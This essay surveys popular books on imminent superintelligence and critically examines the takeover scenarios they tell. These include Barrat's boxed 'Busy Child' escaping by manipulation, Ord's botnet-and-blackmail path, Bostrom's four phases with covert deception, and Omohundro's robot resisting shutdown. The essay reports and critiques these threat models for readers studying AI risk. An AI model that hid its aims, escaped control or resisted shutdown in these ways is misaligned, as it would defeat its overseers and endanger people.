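# Popular books on imminent superintelligence and the catastrophes they narrate

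## What these books are and the ideas they rest on

Since 2005, about a dozen authors have written non-fiction books telling general readers that machines may soon match human minds and then far surpass them. All of these books use two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work people can do. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A book belongs to the genre if it is non-fiction for people outside the field, its author holds that AGI or superintelligence may be near, and it describes a catastrophe, either as a long story or in a page or two.

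These criteria exclude novels, films and the technical papers in which most of the ideas first appeared. They also exclude books by sceptics. Cory Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (June 2026) is a popular book about AI with plenty of alarm in it, but according to ICWA's review *Who serves whom?* (2026), Doctorow regards the industry as a bubble and worries about warehouse workers and drivers who must keep to a pace set by an algorithm.

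The main titles are these:

| Year | Title | Author | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near* | Ray Kurzweil | promises |
| 2013 | *Our Final Invention* | James Barrat | warns |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | warns |
| 2017 | *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark | warns and promises |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | warns |
| 2020 | *The Precipice* | Toby Ord | warns, with AI as one risk among several |
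| 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | warns |
| 2026 | *The God Test* | Robert Wright | weighs both outcomes |
| 2026 | *Obsolete* | Garrison Lovely | warns |
| 2026 | *The AGI Chronicles* | Kevin Roose | reports |
| announced | *Smarter Than Us* | Geoffrey Hinton with Patchen Barss | warns, to judge by the publisher's description |

Most of these authors write to warn. Kurzweil, an inventor, is the main exception. Kurzweil looks forward to the "singularity" of the title, the point past which technical change is too fast for anyone to foresee its results, though one chapter covers the perils. Tegmark, a physicist, falls between these positions. The reading list in the Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* describes *Life 3.0* as a set of scenarios that range from utopia to extinction. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*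 only just counts as a popular book. It reached the bestseller lists, but Oxford University Press published it and Brundage (2015) reviewed it for an academic journal in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

The books of 2026 are harder to sort, because journalists wrote most of them. Lovely's *Obsolete* sets out to answer the questions a doubtful reader would ask, such as whether people could just unplug the AI. In *Sam Altman Would Hate It*, the post that announced the book, Lovely wrote that the only response that adequately avoids the dangers is to stop. Wright puts the great change 10 to 20 years away and wants governments and companies to slow down and consult. *AI*, Scialabba's (2026) review of Wright's *The God Test*, calls the book neither alarmist nor boosterish.

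Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, comes closest to plain reporting. In *About*, the introduction to a newsletter on the project, he explains that he took it on because the industry runs on self-deleting messages and house parties, and nobody seemed to be writing anything down. Catastrophe appears in such a book mostly as something its subjects fear. According to the summary in WKNO's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), the executives behind the technology have been fighting over the danger for a decade or more. The publisher of Hinton and Barss's *Smarter Than Us* was still taking advance orders in October 2026, and on its page for the book it promises an account of why machines may soon surpass people and what people can still do about it. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks that today's AI descends from.

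### The ideas

A system would count as AGI if it could do any desk job in an office, from the accounts to the legal letters, and pick up a new one when the work changed. A chess program does not count, however well it plays. Lovely prefers to define AGI by its effect on everybody else. *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!* (Lovely, 2026) reprints the *Financial Times* summary, in which AGI means that a tiny and very well-funded group is trying to make the reader obsolete.

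Superintelligence is a much higher standard, because such a system would do better mathematics than the best mathematician and also out-negotiate the best diplomat. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two ways of getting there. A mind like ours could run a million times faster, or a mind could be better in quality. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would probably never arrive at a human insight even if it ran at enormous speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only faster minds, and that people should think about better ones instead.

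Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. It is fast if a laboratory's system equals the engineers who built it on Monday and they can no longer follow its work by Friday, and slow if the same progress takes twenty years, with elections, court cases and a few bad accidents along the way. The speed matters a great deal to the stories because a slow takeoff gives people time to notice what is happening and rival laboratories time to catch up, so that no single machine gets far ahead of everything else.

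The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which an AI improves AI design, including its own, faster and faster. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

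In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from *Our Final Invention*, Barrat calls this argument a simple and elegant proof. Its premises show, more or less by definition, that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs. But they don't establish how long each further step would take, so they don't prove that the improvements would amount to an "explosion".

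Good's premises are compatible with an intelligence explosion, but also with steady or slowing progress. Suppose the first machine needs twelve months to design its successor, and each successor needs half the time of the one before. The waits are 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and their total never passes 24, so in theory any number of generations fits inside two years. Now suppose each improvement is harder to find than the last, by just enough to cancel the designer's extra ability. Every generation then takes twelve months, and the machines improve steadily without an explosion. If the difficulty grows faster still, the waits lengthen and progress slows. Vinge saw no reason why each step should not come sooner than the last. That is a fair challenge to sceptics, but it does not prove that the steps would speed up.

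Good considered the objection that nobody would pay for a machine as clever as a person when people are so easy to find. Good replied that for double the money the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. On this view, the distance from human level to far above it is short. Good had worked with Alan Turing on the wartime codebreaking machines at Bletchley Park and assessed an early neural network for IBM in 1960. Good thought such networks were as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine, a guess that has held up well. Good also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, but none did.

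Later writers often cut Good's best-known sentence short. Good wrote that the machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that this proviso almost always gets lost. The web collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, at organism.earth, stops just before it, although Vinge quoted the proviso in 1993. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat found that Good later took this back. In an unread autobiographical note for an award in 1998, Good wrote that "survival" should probably be "extinction", since international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. The same argument thus led Good first to the hope and later to the fear that now divide the genre.

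Good's argument concerns only the power of machines. To argue that a powerful machine would do harm, the books rely on two further claims.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of an AI whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. More of that skill makes the AI better at counting sand but does not lead it to question whether sand is worth counting.

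Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, though many people feel that a truly brilliant mind would recognize a pointless goal and stop. He draws first on David Hume, who held that a belief moves people to act only if they already have some desire. But the thesis can survive without Hume. Even if there are moral truths, and anybody who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a first-rate planner.

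The thesis is about which minds are possible, but the danger depends on which minds engineers actually build. In 2012 Bostrom made the separate and more doubtful remark that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. Engineers now train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, which is very different from typing in a one-line goal, so anyone who repeats the remark today needs a new argument for it.

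Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. For example, a monk restoring a chapel and a man building a racing car both need to raise money. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made the case for machines in a paper on what he called the basic AI drives, using a chess-playing robot as his example.

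In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute lecture, Omohundro (2009) argues that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play once somebody switches it off, so it will rate being switched off as a very bad outcome and act to prevent it. More computing time, energy and matter would help it play better, as they would help with almost anything, and nothing in its goal tells it to care whose they are. It will also protect the goal itself. Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading an agent that loves books to burn them. By the agent's present standard that would be a disaster, so it has reason to resist such changes in advance. Omohundro says the resulting machine behaves "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Roose used the same word in *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), telling CBS News that people now face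 "very intelligent, charming sociopaths".

Omohundro uses economics to explain why a machine would pursue a goal single-mindedly. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles and waste fuel. An economic theorem shows that an agent avoids every such trap only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a single score, its utility function. Omohundro argues that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove its own inconsistencies, and so drift towards being a maximiser.

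In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. The logic is simple, but it is doubtful whether a given machine fits it. Bostrom restated the idea more carefully, arguing that self-preservation follows only if an agent's goal extends some way into the future. A robot that cared only about the best move in its current position would gain little by surviving until tomorrow. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", since people can do things for instrumental reasons, such as filing tax returns, without feeling an urge to do them. Omohundro claimed only that these behaviours appear when designers take no special precautions. How far the claim holds in formal models is harder to judge, and critics dispute it.

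The two claims come together in the genre's best-known image, an AI told to make paperclips that turns the world's metal into them. The harm comes from how the AI pursues a harmless goal. Scialabba notes that Wright doesn't think this is the only way disaster could happen, or the most likely.

### The plot before the books

The story is much older than the arguments. On 13 June 1863, *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, ran a front-page letter signed "Cellarius", written by Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reproduces the page. The letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, applied Darwin's new theory to clocks and steam engines and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". In the letter no machine plots or rebels, and the change takes ages. Butler expected it to be fairly comfortable,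 since machines would need people to feed them, mend them and build their young. Yet the letter ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves. Butler later developed the idea in the novel *Erewhon*.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) supplied the idea of a rebellion, along with the word "robot". A factory sells artificial workers to the whole world. They rise up and kill everyone but one builder, then find that they cannot make more of themselves because the formula has been burned. Butler's machines keep people alive because they need them to reproduce, a need Čapek's robots discover too late. Software has no such need, since one program can copy another in seconds, so the later books cannot offer it as a reason to hope that machines would spare people.

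In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would succeed humans within the next few decades, rather than in the distant future Butler had imagined. He welcomed this because he saw the robots as humanity's offspring. Five years later, in an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge cited Moravec's estimates of computing power and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but he was much less optimistic about the result. Two of the essay's arguments recur in the later books. The first is that boxing, which means keeping an AI cut off from the internet and the outside world, would fail. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over the years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also provided a way out. The second argument is that no ban can hold, because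 each advance in automation is so valuable that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Vinge offered little support for this claim. Lovely, who studied how the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s helped turn Ronald Reagan towards arms control, came to think that stopping is ambitious but achievable.

By 2008 all the parts of the modern plot were in place. Omohundro wrote in one sentence that the chess robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Escape from human control, self-replication and the taking of resources recur, in varying order, in book after book. Butler's machines don't need to take anything, since attendants bring them whatever they need. The replicators K. Eric Drexler imagined in 1986 are microscopic machines whose whole danger is that they consume living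 matter to make more of themselves.

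## Our Final Invention, Human Compatible and The Precipice: the plot in short form

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, put these parts together as a story in 2013. "The Busy Child", the opening chapter of his *Our Final Invention*, goes from a machine in a sealed room to the end of life on Earth. Until then the argument had stayed mainly within science fiction and a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts, according to a review of the book on Scientific American's former blog network. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told his version in about a page of *The Precipice* (2020). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, gave a similar warning in *Human Compatible* (2019) with hardly any story.

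### The Busy Child

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* opens with an AI rewriting its own program on a supercomputer. Each rewrite takes a few minutes, builds on the last, and makes the AI 3 per cent more intelligent. Its makers, who call it the Busy Child, used to let it read the internet, but they now expect an intelligence explosion and have cut every cable and wireless link. The AI passes human level, and after two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person.

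These figures are consistent. At 3 per cent per rewrite, a thousandfold gain takes about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes or so for two days. But Barrat assumes without argument that the gain stays at 3 per cent. If each rewrite gained only half as much as the last, the machine would never get more than about 6 per cent above its starting point.

Barrat doesn't need to say what the Busy Child is for, because he relies on instrumental convergence. Whatever the machine's goal, a sealed room limits its access to resources and leaves it dependent on whoever controls its power supply. Its makers may now wish they had programmed it to be friendly, but it is too late, since the machine would protect its present goals.

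To show what an AI's makers are up against, Barrat asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by talking mice. The prisoner might tempt them with money, immortality, or a recipe for cheese torte, along with plans for a molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that rearranges atoms and could turn the mice's rubbish into more torte. The cleverest offer is protection. The prisoner tells the mice that their enemies, the cats, are no doubt building a superintelligence of their own, and that only the prisoner can defend them against it. In the human version, the AI warns nation X that nation Y is about to win the race to superintelligence.

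The machine could also copy itself into a team that rehearses the escape hundreds of times. It could threaten its makers, or hide its compressed code in software it gives them. It could play dead, hoping that somebody would connect a laptop to find out what had gone wrong. The makers' one unbreakable rule is never to connect the machine to a network, and a single lapse would ruin them.

Barrat never shows the escape, which is the step a doubtful reader would most want to see. He lists the tactics, asserts that a team of such machines would overwhelm any human guards, and resumes the story with "But say an ASI escapes" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The comparison with mice makes the omission less noticeable, because everybody already believes that a person could outwit a mouse. It is uncertain whether the machine would be as far above its makers as people are above mice.

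Once free, the Busy Child hides copies of itself on cloud servers and in botnets (networks of hijacked computers). It could seize the systems that supply electricity, fuel and water, and blackmail people into making whatever it needs. Barrat thinks it would more likely use technology people have barely begun to explore. For example, it might teach people to build assemblers that copy themselves, promising that these will turn desert sand into food. The assemblers would instead convert everything within reach, including people, into raw material for computers or spaceships, though the machine would bear people no ill will. Anyone the assemblers missed would burn or suffocate in the waste heat.

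Barrat's arithmetic goes wrong at this point. He allows a minute and a half for each round of copying, and counts 68 billion assemblers after ten hours. That total takes 36 doublings, which at his rate would need only 54 minutes. To take ten hours, each doubling would have to last nearly seventeen minutes. The slip hardly affects the argument, since growth at either speed would soon use up the planet. The more important questions are whether anyone could build such an assembler and where it would get the energy to keep doubling.

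A worse problem is that Barrat calls extinction likely unless people start preparing very carefully, but also writes that any behaviour people can imagine in a superintelligence is potentially as true as any other. If so, a machine that spares everyone is as credible as one that kills everyone. His case therefore has to rest on the few drives he thinks theorists can predict, but knowing what a machine would want doesn't establish that it could get it.

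Barrat's long version gives readers a sense of what it would be like to guard something smarter than themselves, which no definition of superintelligence does. But it ties a general worry to one speculative technology. Readers who don't believe in the assemblers may dismiss the whole warning, though a machine could take people's resources without that technology. Each added detail is one more thing that has to come true, even if it makes the story feel more likely.

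A new edition of *Our Final Invention* came out in July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The publisher's description, reproduced in LoveReading's *Our Final Invention by James Barrat*, advertises an "urgent new preface" and credits the book with predicting much of the "intelligence explosion" now spreading through the culture. This is a looser use of Good's term, because the AI of 2023 was spreading very fast but not redesigning itself faster and faster.

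Barrat's follow-up book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, starts from generative AI, which produces text and pictures on request. His new complaint, as Publishers Weekly's review summarises it, is that technology companies have tied themselves to systems they can't fully control. Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion* points out that people already use ChatGPT to write emails, so the danger no longer begins with a secret machine. The ending is much the same. A superintelligence, now perhaps a million times more intelligent than people, would probably try to destroy them and take over the world.

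### Ord's page

*Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from Ord's book in Nautilus, begins with the machine's motives. Engineers often train AI by reinforcement learning, rewarding a system for certain results so that it learns to produce them. Nobody can write a reward that covers everything people value, and nobody can yet infer all those values from how people behave, so the system would get a flawed copy of them. If it were intelligent enough, it would resist being turned off or altered, for the same reasons as Omohundro's chess robot. It would also expect people to try both if they understood its aims, so it would hide those aims until nobody could stop it.

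In the full chapter, which a reader copied out in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord argues that such a machine would see that nobody wanted it to conquer the world, and would turn to deceit for that reason. He is answering sceptics who joke that it would be smart enough to conquer the world but too stupid to see this. Researchers don't know how to build a machine that would respond to the mismatch between its values and people's by correcting its own values instead of trying to defeat those who object to them.

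The takeover begins when the AI gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers, ready to carry on if someone deletes the original. Ord thinks it would already be practically impossible to destroy, because of the political obstacles to erasing every hard drive that might hold a copy. It then hijacks millions of computers to form a botnet, which gives it far more computing power. It steals from the bank accounts it finds there and uses the money, blackmail and propaganda to recruit people. By now it is as powerful as a rich criminal underworld and much harder to get rid of. It doesn't need robots, because it can get people to act for it. Ord points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to get others to fight.

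The AI still has to get from there to control of the world, and Ord suggests five ways:

- running millions or billions of cooperating copies on most of the world's computers;
- using the stolen computing power to make itself far more intelligent;
- inventing new weapons or economic technologies;
- manipulating the leaders of the major powers;
- having its human helpers cripple everyone else with weapons of mass destruction.

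In the book Ord admits that this last stage is "more speculative", but the magazine excerpt leaves those words out.

The early steps are convincing because criminals have already done each of them, though no gang has done them all at once on anything like this scale. The three conquerors show that a person can gain enormous power by persuading others, but they are weaker evidence because they are rare successes among the many who tried.

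Ord calls his scenario a lower bound on what is possible, because a superintelligence could do at least as well as a plan that people can think of, and might well find a better one. But a plan is a lower bound only if it works. The familiar steps make the AI the equivalent of a very large criminal organisation, and everything beyond that is conjecture.

Ord has since come to doubt one of the five endings. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he said that AI systems improving themselves would probably not set off an intelligence explosion (Wiblin, 2026). His scenario doesn't need one, because it has four other endings, whereas everything in Barrat's story follows from the two-day climb.

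### One in ten

Ord also estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with human values, at about 1 in 10 over the next century. That is more than half of the 1 in 6 he gave for all causes together. An existential catastrophe is anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, so it includes both extinction and a future in which people live on under a machine's control. Ord said he was not claiming AI would cause extinction, because people might be the most interesting thing within its reach.

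Ord explained the figure in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He thought there was a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a 20 per cent chance that they would lose control of their future. He multiplied the two to get 10 per cent.

Ord said that his 50 per cent roughly matched surveys of AI experts and of the public. The 20 per cent depends much more on his own judgement. His main reason was that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. A 2016 survey that he cites in the book suggests a lower figure, since only half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from AGI at 5 per cent or more. Replacing the 20 per cent with 5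 lowers the total from 10 per cent to 2.5.

That wouldn't trouble Ord much. He told his interviewers that 2 per cent was not very different from his own figure, that modest evidence could shift an estimate like this by a factor of five, and that people should do much the same things whichever figure is right. His estimate is good enough to rank AI above asteroids as a risk, but too rough for uses that need precision.

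He also considered the hope that nobody would switch on a machine they knew to be so dangerous. He answered that the danger will never be that clear. Some developers will put it at 50 per cent and others at 2 per cent, and those who think it small will go ahead.

### Russell's two problems

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) uses a robot sent to fetch coffee to make Omohundro's argument about being switched off. He takes his examples of what might follow from films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills four of the five astronauts on its ship to stop them interfering with its mission. In *Transcendence*, a scientist's uploaded mind copies itself onto millions of computers, quickly makes a fortune on the stock market and plans a much bigger machine. This is roughly Ord's sequence, which Russell covers in a few sentences. His later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem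 of Control*, omits the films and states the conclusion in one sentence.

Russell uses two comparisons where Barrat uses a story. He calls the first the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have only as much future as humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Emmons, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, cited the passage as an explanation that sounds like a human being.

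The comparison with gorillas needs no takeover plot, because humans never plotted against gorillas but cleared forests for reasons of their own. One weakness of the comparison is that engineers have at least some say in what their machines will pursue, while gorillas had no say in what humans would want.

Russell's other comparison is about how machines might use that influence badly. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. In the version retold in AI and Faith's review of the book, his food, drink and family all turned to gold, and he died in misery and starvation. The King Midas problem is that a machine may achieve exactly the objective people gave it, even though they forgot to mention something they cared about. Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers specify an objective and the machine optimises it. While machines are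 weak, people can usually notice the mistake and fix it. With a machine more intelligent than its makers, he writes, "it will achieve the objective, and we lose". In stories about three wishes, he notes, the third always undoes the first two, but a superintelligent machine might not let people undo their request.

His real-life example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, whose objective is to get clicks. It can get them by showing people things they like, but Russell argues that it can get more by making people's views more extreme, which nobody asked it to do, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but his argument doesn't support that claim, because it explains why the software would gain by shifting people's opinions without showing how far it has shifted them.

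Russell's argument depends less on an intelligence explosion than Barrat's does. Russell thinks an explosion would leave no time to solve the problem of control, but he accepts that one might never happen. He also doubts that intelligence fits on a single scale, which would make it hard to say what "a thousand times more intelligent" means.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell blames fixed objectives for the danger, so he wants machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. He argues that such a machine would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off.

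An example with invented numbers shows why. A household robot is deciding whether to get rid of an old piano. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the owner would be pleased, which scores 10 points, and a 30 per cent chance that she would be upset, which scores −15. If it goes ahead and she can't stop it, the average score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5. If she can stop it, and does so only when she would be upset, the bad case scores 0 and the average rises to 7. Since the robot's only aim is to do well by its owner, it has a reason to keep the off-switch working. The coffee robot has no such reason, because nothing its owner does could lead it to conclude that its aim is wrong.

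In the same example, the remedy could fail if the robot becomes certain that she wants the piano gone. Both averages are then 10, so the robot gains nothing from the off-switch. If it also believes that she sometimes presses the switch by mistake, it would do better without one. The robot must therefore stay unsure about the right things, even after years of watching her.

Another difficulty, which Russell concedes, is that the objectives are spread among eight billion people. Ord similarly lists among the obstacles to alignment that people have different values, change them and are often unsure of them. The proposal would also mean replacing part of the field's foundations. Russell argued in a later essay that developers will find the standard model harder and harder to use because they can't specify objectives completely and correctly. That gives companies a commercial reason to change,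 though they could instead patch each bad objective as they find it.

Russell says so little about a takeover that critics have no plot to pick apart. Vernon's *Church Times* review, *AI and forgetting being human*, praised him for avoiding unnecessary hype. This brevity also leaves Russell room for a specific design that engineers can test and criticise, which neither Barrat's chapter nor Ord's scenario provides. But Russell explains why a machine might resist being switched off without saying much about how it could succeed against everyone who wanted to stop it.

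Leslie (2019), in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review for *Nature*, praised Russell's account of how people misuse AI today but was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Leslie mocked Russell's smaller examples, such as a household robot that cooks the family cat to feed a hungry child, and saw no intelligence in them. The criticism is partly fair, because a machine clever enough to threaten the world would know that the family loved the cat, so the example suits a much weaker machine. But Leslie's joke does not address the orthogonality thesis, which allows a machine to know what people care about without caring about it too.

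Russell's restraint did not keep film imagery out of the newspapers either. At a meeting whose rules barred naming the speakers, he guessed that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was strictly off the record. According to his account, quoted in Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, the *Daily Telegraph* published the remark under his name less than two hours later, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

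## Superintelligence (2014): a takeover in four phases

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a year after Barrat's book. Bostrom, a philosopher who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote for readers willing to work through equations and long notes. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book "a dense meditation". Barrat had asserted that a superintelligence would outwit its guards, while Bostrom tried to show why it might, in steps that critics attacked one at a time.

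### The argument

Bostrom's case has four premises:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.
2. Its final goals could be almost anything (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Whatever those goals are, it would probably seek more and more resources (instrumental convergence).
4. People consist of useful resources, and they depend on many others to stay alive.

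It follows that the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that leave nobody alive.

John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, quotes the passage where Bostrom puts his premises together using "may", "could easily" and "would likely". The argument, if it works, therefore establishes a serious possibility. Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, complained that Bostrom never gives a probability, and guessed from the tone that he meant at least one half. That guess was fair, since Bostrom thought catastrophe was the more likely outcome as things stood, according to Miles in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*.

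The argument depends most on the first premise. Without it, the other three describe something like a ruthless company with strange aims and a large appetite for resources, which still has to pay for what it wants or risk a fight it could lose. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states without qualification that a superintelligence has the means to control every resource on Earth. Bostrom wrote only that it may have such power, and most of the dispute is about how likely that is.

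He gets to the first premise by way of a fast takeoff. As Brundage explains, Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

speed of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, optimization power grows only as fast as they can add to it. At what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers do. Good's feedback loop can then drive further improvement, unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as optimization power.

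Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another in a hypothetical race. If AI systems double in ability once a year, the second laboratory's system is about 71 per cent as capable as the leader's, and neither laboratory dominates. If they double once a week, six months is 26 doublings, and the leader's system is about 67 million times as capable.

Brundage admired the book but reported several doubts about this step. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each using different mental tools. He saw no single place to improve it, so he couldn't see how one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's neural networks, thought AI research might stall as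 problems became exponentially harder, which could also explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent.

Hanson's objection to the first premise is the strongest, because even a very fast takeoff would give nobody a decisive advantage if every laboratory shared in it. Grace's objection is less direct, because her evidence concerns spending on human researchers, who don't become more intelligent as the budget grows.

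An agent must also be willing to use its lead. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to conquer the world. Bostrom discusses this case and thinks an AI would be less likely to hold back, since it might have none of the scruples and internal disagreements that restrain governments.

### Six superpowers and four phases

Bostrom imagines the takeover itself in chapter 6. It draws on six abilities that he calls superpowers, listed here from *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group:

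| Superpower | What an AI would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | stealing computers, money and infrastructure, or escaping |
| Technology research | creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
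| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI has the hacking superpower only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation put together. Being better than any one person isn't enough. But one superpower can lead to others. For example, an AI that is superb at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks.

In the first phase, **pre-criticality**, researchers build a seed AI, a fairly modest system that is good at improving its own design. It becomes more and more useful to them in that work. The second phase, **recursive self-improvement**, starts when the AI becomes the main source of its own progress. This sets off an intelligence explosion, during which the AI may develop any superpowers it doesn't already have.

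During **covert preparation**, the AI makes a robust long-term plan and pretends to be nice. If its makers have confined it, it escapes during this phase by manipulating them or by hacking. **Overt implementation** begins when the AI no longer needs secrecy. The AI then carries out its plan openly and may start by killing people, perhaps with weapons made by nanotechnology, so that nobody can oppose it.

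The story has no war, because the AI has effectively won by the time anybody knows it is an enemy. That is frightening, but it also spares Bostrom from describing how the AI would fight armed and alert opponents. The outcome depends heavily on the speed of the second phase, since in a slow takeoff the AI would have to keep up its pretence for years while engineers studied it.

Bostrom argues that an AI wouldn't need to be good at everything. He imagines a "wise singleton", a unified agent with no opponents that is patient and careful about threats to its existence. He thinks such an agent could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence, or with strong abilities in only a few narrow areas. By his estimate, the matter and energy there could support at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations, the equivalent of 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives. But because he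 defines the singleton as having no opponents, the example shows only how little ability an agent would need after it had already won.

Bostrom vouches for very little of the detail. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) noted the book's "mights" and "coulds" and quoted his admission that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of the book by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, reports that he said his equations were "intended for illustration only". In one of them intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, and he points out that physical limits would intervene before then. He also wrote that if people learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, they would have no idea what it could do, and that it might only be very good at IQ tests.

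This candour is less useful than it sounds, because Bostrom doesn't say which of his points he expects to be wrong. Being wrong about the weapons would hardly change the argument, but being wrong about the fast takeoff would remove most of the support for the first premise.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the opening chapters the best survey of the subject he had seen, but he was much less impressed by the rest. He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity, assumes that more of it means correspondingly more power, and ends up with a practically omnipotent machine.

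Bostrom pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over other animals. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom likened the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis suggested it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice.

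Members of the reading group argued about the same point. One wrote that people 20,000 years ago were closer in ability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. On that view, human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge. Another replied that Stone Age people had spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of that accumulated knowledge, so the importance of shared knowledge is weaker evidence against Bostrom than it first appears.

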